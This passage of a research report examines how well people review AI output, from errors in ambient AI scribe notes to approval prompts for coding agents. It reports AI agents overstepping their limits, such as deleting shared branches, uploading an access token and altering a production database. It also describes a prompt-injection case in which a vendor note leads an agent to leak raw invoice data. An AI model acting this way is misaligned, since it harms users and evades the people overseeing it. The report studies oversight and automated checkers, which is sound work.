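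These ratings don't show what share of errors physicians catch. The physicians assessed drafts of their own visits, so the count excludes any errors they missed. Taylor and colleagues also did not report whether the errors the physicians found remained in the signed notes. The physicians knew they were looking for errors, which may have made them more careful than usual.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares drafts with final notes from 200 visits with 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine. The researchers sorted 713 edited passages by content, and a passage could belong to several categories.

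| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "one pump" of an epilepsy drug became "500 mg" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Everyday or medical wording | 7.2% | "pain" became "myalgia" |
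| Certainty | 4.1% | "due to" became "likely due to" |
| Politeness and rapport | 3.1% | "It was a pleasure to see" the patient added |

Most edits changed medical content. Some seem to correct plain mistakes, such as when a clinician changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. In another case, the draft stated a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, and the clinician changed it to a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. But many edits only added detail to a statement that was already true. The researchers did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, and they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their percentages describe the edits clinicians made, not the errors they missed.

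Clinicians edit AI-drafted notes for several reasons besides accuracy. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine. Seventeen talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 about billing, coding and legal requirements, and 26 about making notes more professional or quicker to read. One neurosurgeon made sure the note recorded how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because the insurer would not approve an operation without it. Such an edit may be essential for the patient even if the AI made no error.

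The interviews also turned up plausible mistakes that only someone who was at the visit would recognize. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Another included a chemotherapy order for a different patient, which a nurse had come in to discuss during the visit. Several clinicians complained that the draft presented a diagnosis as definite when they had said "possibly".

O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note properly. At that rate, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half on review, which gives them a strong reason to skim.

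### Why omissions are harder to catch

Omissions were the most common fault in the Davis pilot. Physicians found them in 18% of the drafts they rated, invented statements in 11.5%, and real statements that were misreported or should have been left out in 9.3%. *For the record* cites similar research in which 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something important that the note left out, while 1.47% of note sentences contained something invented. The invented sentences were more often dangerous, with 44% rated as major compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

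Readers can at least notice a false statement. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic where the AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a report that the patient was having no fun. A cardiologist reading the note will notice these errors even if they remember nothing about the visit.

Physicians can't find an omission just by reading the draft, because the rest of the note is intact. They have to remember the conversation or check the draft against a list of what such a note should contain. One of the Davis drafts left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication, an error the physician rated four out of five for severity. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI systems tend to fill gaps with plausible language,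 which makes omissions even harder to see.

The draft may also omit a negative finding. One clinician in the Irvine interviews said that editing the patient's history usually meant adding "pertinent negatives", such as a symptom the patient had denied. If the note doesn't mention chest pain, the next doctor can't tell whether the patient had none or nobody asked.

Checking the note against the transcript would expose some of these gaps, but it would miss anything not said aloud, such as a patient pointing to a sore arm or a doctor feeling a lump without mentioning it. Some clinicians at Irvine have started describing such things aloud during the visit. Like the developers who write better instructions for their coding agents, they prevent faults before there is a draft to review, though this may make the conversation stranger for the patient.

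Another approach is to give the scribe a camera. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports only 10 omissions among 2,160 pieces of information in simulated medication histories, along with 36 wrong entries. One wrong entry recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. This error is as hard to notice as an omission because readers expect to see "none known".

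### Who cut the errors from 63.6% to 7.8%?

To support the case for human review, O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The finding comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. The physicians composed these notes themselves and the software only transcribed their words, so no language model chose what to include.

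A professional transcriptionist then corrected each note, and the physician reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared each version with their own careful transcription of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or legal disputes.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
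| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition output | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists account for 106 of the 121 notes that review cleared of such errors, or nearly nine in ten. They were trained to find these errors, and that was their whole job. A physician using an AI scribe usually gets a draft that no one has corrected, so the drop from 63.6% to 7.8% doesn't show what that physician's review achieves.

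The physicians themselves brought the rate down from 14.7% to 7.8%. They removed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them but only 29% of all errors (from 461 to 328), which suggests that they paid more attention to the mistakes that mattered. These are net figures, since physicians can also introduce errors while editing. They might have caught a larger share if they had reviewed the raw text, where many mistakes were more obvious. But they were checking words they had dictated themselves, which should be easier than checking a model's summary of a conversation.

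If the physicians in the Davis pilot also caught half of the serious errors, and the drafts they rated were typical, about 200 of the 7,545 signed notes would still have contained one. The pilot did not measure this number, which could be much lower or higher.

The signed versions of the dictated notes had 4.7% as many missing words as the raw output, and 3.7% as many errors of all other kinds. The difference is small, perhaps because a missing word often leaves a visibly broken sentence. When the sentence still makes sense, reviewers can miss the omission at every check. One physician dictated an order for the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

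Some physicians evidently did not read the whole note. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. The physicians could have noticed the marks without remembering what they had dictated.

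## Why rare errors are missed, and what planted errors can do

As models improve, reviewers of AI-drafted notes and messages will read more sound drafts before they reach a faulty one. Psychologists have studied similar work since the 1940s, mostly with radar screens, baggage X-rays and medical images. They have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and also as a session goes on.

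### People miss what they seldom find

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search mock X-ray images of baggage for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. They also spent less time searching when targets were rarer, the Association for Psychological Science reports.

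*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures alone don't show whether targets were missed because they were rare or because they were hard to spot, so experiments that vary how often targets appear provide better evidence. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications.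 They found that rarity had a large effect on people's decisions, and found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

### A stricter threshold or a weaker eye

A reviewer may start missing more faults because they have become less willing to object or less able to tell faulty drafts from sound ones. Suppose every draft arouses some suspicion, faulty drafts arouse more on average, and the reviewer objects once suspicion passes a threshold. A less willing reviewer has a higher threshold and objects less often to faulty and sound drafts alike, while for a less able reviewer, the suspicion aroused by the two kinds of draft overlaps more. The sensitivity measure *d′* falls when ability falls but doesn't change when only the threshold moves.

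| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | *d′* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| After raising the threshold | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| After losing ability | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |

The last two reviewers miss the same number of faults. The one with the higher threshold has stopped objecting in doubtful cases, and would catch 84% of faults again if persuaded to object more readily. The other reviewer could reach 84% only by making far more false rejections.

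In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, rarity mainly raised the threshold, by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). The change in ability was small and could have been due to chance. The true rise in the threshold is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

Raising the threshold can be perfectly sensible. As before, *p* is the fault rate, *L* the harm from a missed fault and *K* the harm from a needless rejection. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and faulty drafts, the threshold that minimises total harm is

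*t* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)*K* ÷ *pL*],

where *t* counts standard deviations above the average suspicion that a sound draft arouses. Take a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, and let a missed fault do nine times as much harm as a needless rejection. When 10% of drafts are faulty, the best threshold is 1 and the reviewer catches 84% of the faults. When 1% are faulty, it is about 2.2 and the reviewer catches 42%. A tenfold fall in faults thus halves the catch rate of a reviewer who makes the best possible use of their suspicions. If an organisation finds 42% too low, either a missed fault does more harm than the reviewer assumed, or the reviewer needs better evidence.

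The effect may be weaker at approval gates than in the laboratory, because most reviewers of drafts never learn whether an approval was correct. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, since this keeps confirming that targets are rare. They also describe a road-hazard task and a blood-cell task in which the shift appeared only with such feedback. These experiments used pictures, so the size of the effect for messages, notes or commands is uncertain.

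### What happens during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed submarines more often the longer their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the resulting Clock Test. Participants watched a pointer that moved one step every second and reported when it skipped a step, which happened only 12 times in 20 minutes. Some watched for two hours without a break.

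*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Participants who rested for 30 minutes after the first half-hour recovered fully. A telephone message urging people to try harder also improved detection sharply, but warning them to expect more signals during a certain period had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) finds the strongest support for a stricter threshold and for lapses, when the person isn't attending at all. Evidence for a loss of ability is harder to interpret because people in these tests raise so few false alarms. If false alarms are already near zero, a stricter threshold can lower only the detections, and the calculation then shows a loss of ability that may not have occurred (Klein and Feltmate,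 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

The decline may be partly another form of the rarity effect. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies which suggests that people start a watch expecting too many signals and report them less often as they learn the true rate. A new reviewer of AI-prepared drafts could adjust in the same way over days or weeks.

Mackworth's curve, including the half-hour figure, may not apply directly to drafts, because his signals vanished in a moment, while a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer acts. Klein and Feltmate note that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, reviewing this research in 1971, concluded that detection doesn't decline for signals that stay visible. Reviewers can still read less of each draft as the day goes on, but that may be because they choose to spend less time looking at it.

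### When better drafts mean fewer released faults

If reviewers catch a smaller share of faults as drafts improve, part of the improvement is lost in review. The share of all drafts that are faulty and approved is *p*(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share that are faulty and *c* is the catch rate. Suppose a new model cuts the faulty drafts in every 10,000 from 1,000 to 100, and the catch rate halves from *c* to *c*/2. The number of faulty drafts approved then goes from 1,000(1 − *c*) to 100(1 − *c*/2), so it does not fall tenfold as the number of faulty drafts did.

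| Catch rate | Faults released before | Faults released after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% to 15% | 700 | 85 | 8.2 times fewer |
| 67% to 33% | 333 | 67 | 5 times fewer |
| 80% to 40% | 200 | 60 | 3.3 times fewer |
| 90% to 45% | 100 | 55 | 1.8 times fewer |
| 98% to 49% | 20 | 51 | 2.6 times more |

The first row may be the most realistic for medical messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients. Reviewers who catch so few errors can't get much worse at catching them, so almost all of the improvement reaches the patients.

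Better drafts mean fewer released faults whenever the fault rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. Since the miss rate can't exceed 100%, a tenfold drop in the fault rate can increase released faults only if reviewers were catching more than 90% of faults before. If the catch rate halves, released faults increase only if it was originally above about 95%.

This assumes that the number of drafts stays the same. If the organisation responds to the better model by sending ten times as many drafts for review, reviewers will receive as many faults as before, and if they catch half as many, they will release more of them. The remaining faults may also be harder to see. A better scribe might stop garbling drug names but still leave out a symptom. Reviewers would then be less able to spot faults as well as less willing to object.

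As drafts improve, the number of faults a reviewer catches can fall faster than the number of faults in the drafts. If faults fall from 1,000 to 100 per 10,000 drafts and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the reviewer catches 40 faults instead of 800. A reviewer who still reads just as carefully has to read twenty times as much for each fault caught, which makes it tempting to skim.

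### Fictional bombs

Airports have faced this problem for years, because almost no passenger carries a bomb. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe the usual remedy, which many countries require. While a screener inspects real luggage, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of some passengers' bags. This gives the screener something to find and measures how often they find it. Airports use the results to identify screeners who detect too few threats.

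An organisation could plant errors in drafts in the same way. A one-off test, such as planting a single dangerous command in a coding session, measures the catch rate only at that time. Planting errors continuously would also show whether the rate falls when the organisation adopts a new model or the workload grows.

The planted faults need to resemble the ones the system makes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives useful examples from an experiment with AI-drafted financial briefs, though the reviewers there were AI models. Some briefs contained a figure from an earlier period, a figure from another company, or two transposed digits. Each looks like an ordinary number, so the reviewer has to check the company's accounts to find the fault. A scheme for clinical notes should also delete true statements to test for omissions. Airports have found realism difficult. Riz à Porta and colleagues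 note that some projected threats contain visual flaws or appear in implausible places, which could make the scheme less effective.

Missing a fake bomb image in a luggage scan harms no one, but a wrong dose planted in a message would reach the patient if the software sent the message. The software should therefore save the original draft and plant the fault in a copy that can't take effect, such as a message without a recipient or a command that can't run. After the reviewer decides, the software discards the copy, reveals the fault and presents the original for review. It also needs to record what the reviewer objected to, because a reviewer who rejects the copy may have missed the planted fault and found a genuine one.

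Feedback on planted cases can change how people judge all the others. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment in which 290 users of a medical labelling app judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells. Of the ordinary images, 20% did. Another set, making up a third of all the images, had known answers, and users received feedback only on those. For a randomly chosen half of the users, 20% of the known-answer images were cancerous, and for the rest 50% were. Users in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. Reviewers of AI drafts may similarly learn to expect no faults if their feedback mostly confirms that drafts are sound.

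A usable estimate of a reviewer's catch rate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 30% to 70%. With 50 of 100, it narrows to about 40% to 60%. A reviewer who handles 40 drafts a day, with a planted error in one of every 50, would take 125 working days to see 100 planted errors. A team of 20 such reviewers would together see that many in a little over six days, so the method can measure changes in a team's catch rate from week to week, but changes in an individual's only about every six months.

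Keeping people alert takes far more planted errors than measuring how alert they are. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of them with targets, among 1,000 images in which targets were rare. People received feedback during the bursts, and they then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But the bursts added 400 images to the work, and Chen and Howe note that the effect of each burst fades within a few dozen images.

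### More false alarms, and the wrong lessons

Planting errors can make reviewers object more often without making them better at telling errors from correct work. Chen and Howe tested this with simulated mammograms, 4% of which contained a target that stood for a tumour. In the standard procedure, two people viewed each image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person viewed each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the overall share with targets to 44%. People found more of the targets in the test images, but the false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed roughly the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

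Their participants were mostly students, and professionals may benefit more. Chen and Howe cite two studies, one of specialists who screen cells for cervical cancer and one of airport screeners, in which bursts of frequent targets improved screeners' ability to tell targets from non-targets and also lowered their threshold for reporting a target. The students in Chen and Howe's first experiment, who searched for letters that were easier to distinguish, also showed weak signs of improvement in this ability.

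The threshold table gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. Suppose 1% of drafts are faulty and planted errors bring a reviewer's raised threshold back to its starting level. Per 10,000 drafts, the reviewer would catch 34 more faulty ones but needlessly reject about 1,350 more sound ones, or roughly 40 for every extra faulty draft caught.

Reviewers may also learn to look for the wrong faults. In another of Wolfe's experiments, which Chen and Howe describe, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Frequent targets helped only when they belonged to the same category as the rare one, as when people were looking for any kind of tool.

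Frequent errors of one kind could draw attention away from others. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment in which people looked for two kinds of target at once. They missed 23% of one kind when both were equally common, and 37.5% when the other kind was four times as common. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* likewise found that people missed more of the rarer kind and took longer to find it. If a hospital plants only wrong doses because they are easy to generate, its reviewers might catch more wrong doses but fewer missing symptoms. Its measured catch rate would still rise, because it planted no missing symptoms for reviewers to overlook.

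Adding more reviewers works poorly when rarity has raised everyone's threshold for flagging an error. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 10% of the blood-cell images were cancerous and students missed 51.1% of those on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because when most people are likely to miss a target, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it.

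The known-answer cases can correct this bias afterwards. Epping and colleagues asked some of the app's users for the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no, and used the known answers to adjust the estimates. Among users for whom 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, the combined verdicts of nine people who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The adjusted average of nine probability estimates missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. However, few approval gates can have nine reviewers, and individuals missed around 60% when their estimates were adjusted but not combined.

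## What users of AI agents approve, one action at a time

Developers who approve a coding agent's actions have to find rare faults during long sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses permission prompts to ask for approval of one action at a time. Anthropic says these prompts can ask a developer for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, most of them probably about safe, routine commands.

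One danger is overreach, when an agent goes beyond its task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples from the company's incident log. Agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live production database.

### What the prompt shows

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent proposes an action and the program checks it against any rules the user has saved. If the rules don't determine whether to allow the action, the program pauses and asks the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, it asks before most actions that edit files, access the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

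*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed agents in commercial use and found that most approval prompts show the raw command on a single line. Technical users can often judge a raw command, but other people usually can't. Some products ask only whether to allow the action, so the user has to guess what they are approving.

Even a programmer may learn little from the command they are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports in the study. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

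A prompt may also include a description of the command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the agent's own model writes this description, so a dangerous command can come with a calm description. Hidden characters can also disguise the command itself.

Sometimes the fault lies in a step before the action the user is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can catch the fault only by finding out what the file contains.

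Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of the prompt matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces, and each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests refused | *d′* | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 s |
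| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 s |

Reviewers with more information refused more requests, both safe and unsafe, but they also became better at telling the two apart. The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. With the short description, people missed more than half of the unsafe requests even though they had only 12 to judge, so fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason. Better information also takes time to review. At 39 seconds per decision, a developer would need more than an hour to review 100 prompts.

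### How users silence the prompts

Users can avoid approving each action by giving the agent standing permission. They can click "don't ask again" on a prompt or write an allow rule that approves a type of command in advance. They can also let the agent edit files in its working folder without asking, or switch to a bypass mode that removes nearly all prompts.

Allow rules differ greatly in how much they permit. A rule that covers only the command for running a project's tests permits little else, while one that covers every Python command permits almost anything, because the agent can write a Python script that deletes files or sends them to another computer.

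Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Rules that allowed any shell command accounted for 5%, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools that allowed nearly as much. If these are percentages of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of only the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users wrote a very broad one. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

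Experienced users let the agent run unattended more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes earlier Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had evidently moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. Stepping in can stop an agent that has gone wrong, but it comes too late if a destructive command has already run.

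### From 93% to 97%

When users do see a prompt, they nearly always approve it. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026 and at 97% in August, so the share of refusals fell by more than half.

Refusals didn't become more common, though there were two reasons to expect that they would. Users who write allow rules stop seeing the prompts they always approve, so the remaining prompts should be more doubtful on average. The users who care least about prompts are also likely to switch them off, which should leave more careful people answering them. Refusals may not have risen because better models proposed fewer bad commands or because users read less. Anthropic may also have counted differently, since it doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything they see.

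Developers describe themselves as fairly attentive. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that close review defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

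### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a coding study to measure how often people catch one. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

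The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). The checker stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Checker stopped it | Checker allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
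| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the checker could have blocked a command, they would have stopped 943 in total, six more than the checker alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the checker caught but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the checker missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so the testers would have been a poor backup for it.

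The testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as they answered more prompts. They stopped about 17% of those early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

This pattern fits approval fatigue, a decline in attention as people answer prompt after prompt. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different stages. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the swap at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in that group, so the 5% could rest on a few people.

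The decline could also come from testers becoming more reluctant to object rather than less attentive. It's impossible to tell which from Anthropic's figures without knowing how often testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 3% of them throughout, as users of Claude Code do, a catch rate of 5% is barely better than refusing prompts at random at the same rate.

### Would developers do better on their own projects?

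The testers were working on someone else's project in an artificial environment, and some may have approved the command because they assumed it could do no harm there. This is plausible because 82.2% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers who could lose their own work or bring down their employer's service might read commands more closely.

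Other features of the experiment should have made the command easier to catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous. It may also have been unrelated to what the agent was doing, because the software changed only the text of the prompt. Real overreach tends to be less obvious. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

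It is therefore hard to say whether the testers' 13.6% is too low or too high for developers at work. The comparison with the checker depends less on the exact figure, because even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would stop about 41%, less than half of the checker's 89%.

But that comparison depends on the test commands, and Anthropic hasn't published them or explained how it chose them. It designed the checker to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the test commands came from those same categories, the checker would probably do worse on subtler cases. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published a week before it began making automated review the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that automated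 review was better than constant confirmation, but noted that the checker would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent evidence for the company's claims about attacks hidden in the material that agents read.

In the experiment, the checker stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, but Anthropic doesn't report how often either wrongly blocked harmless ones. The checker's 89% could therefore in principle come from blocking almost everything. That is unlikely, because an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work in Anthropic's March test, although that test used different actions.

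### When people catch more

People did much better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, for a *d′* of about 1.8.

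Several differences could explain why they caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. Overreach made up 39% of the actions they reviewed, while Anthropic's testers saw it in a single prompt during a long session. There were only 18 prompts, too few for much fatigue, and each described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money involved. The participants did better without long deliberation, spending an average of about eight seconds per prompt.

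Their decisions also varied with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Twelve let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user might welcome the phone call. Participants blocked about 68% of the overreach, not counting the call.

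Given Yan's results, people who approve single actions can probably do better than 13.6%. But the conditions that helped Yan's participants are hard to reproduce in a coding session, where overreach is rare and each task can produce dozens of approval prompts.

### Approval over months

Reviewers may also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. A pull request is a set of code changes that someone must accept before they become part of a project.

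The approval rate for pull requests rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. These approval rates are far lower than the 97% for permission prompts, perhaps because a pull request contains a whole piece of work and reviewers can comment without deciding.

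Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the pattern, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. The researchers did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that all four main agents received updates during the period.

Their comparison with human-written code doesn't settle the question either. Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This counts against a general rise in leniency, but it fits both improving agents and growing complacency about agents in particular. The median delay before a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but it includes the time a pull request spends waiting, so it doesn't measure how carefully anyone read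 the code.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work instead of a planted command. It covers Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Severity ran from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7.

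Anthropic reports that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained harm of severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions under automated review. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

These sessions are more realistic than the experiment, but Anthropic didn't assign people to manual or automated review at random. At the time, users had to opt in to automated review. Those who did may have had different skills, projects or safeguards from those who kept manual approval. They may also have followed Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing actions by hand when changing high-stakes production systems. If they did, manual sessions would have involved production systems more often, and so had more opportunities for severe harm, however well people reviewed.

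The comparison could also understate the checker's advantage. Automated review lets the agent work for longer without interruption, so a session may contain more actions and more chances for something to go wrong. Without knowing what the users in each group were doing, one can't tell whether this bias or the opposite one was larger.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each method had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, and flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both methods were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the systems also flagged dangerous attempts that the checker had blocked. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged or the total number of sessions, so nobody can calculate the rate of harm per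 session from its figures.

The 6.3% figure also doesn't isolate the effect of reading prompts. In manual mode, some commands may run under a broad allow rule without the user seeing a prompt, so the figure may combine harm that people approved with harm they never had a chance to stop. To measure the effect of the review method, Anthropic would have to randomly assign comparable users to each method and count the serious harm across all their sessions, flagged or not.

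## Plans, standing rules and automated checks for agents

Instead of reviewing every action an agent takes, a person can approve a plan before the agent starts, write rules for whole kinds of action, or decide only the cases that an automated checker refers to them. In Anthropic's coding study, testers who reviewed every action stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated checker stopped 89%.

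| Where the person decides | What they see | What they decide | What can slip through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each action | One command or change | Whether it may go ahead now | Faults from earlier steps, and anything the person approves out of habit |
| A whole plan | The steps the agent proposes | Whether the approach is right | Unstated assumptions, and departures from the plan |
| Rules set in advance | A kind of action, with no particular case | Whether the agent may always do it, must ask, or may never do it | Harmful actions of a permitted kind, and those the person approves when asked |
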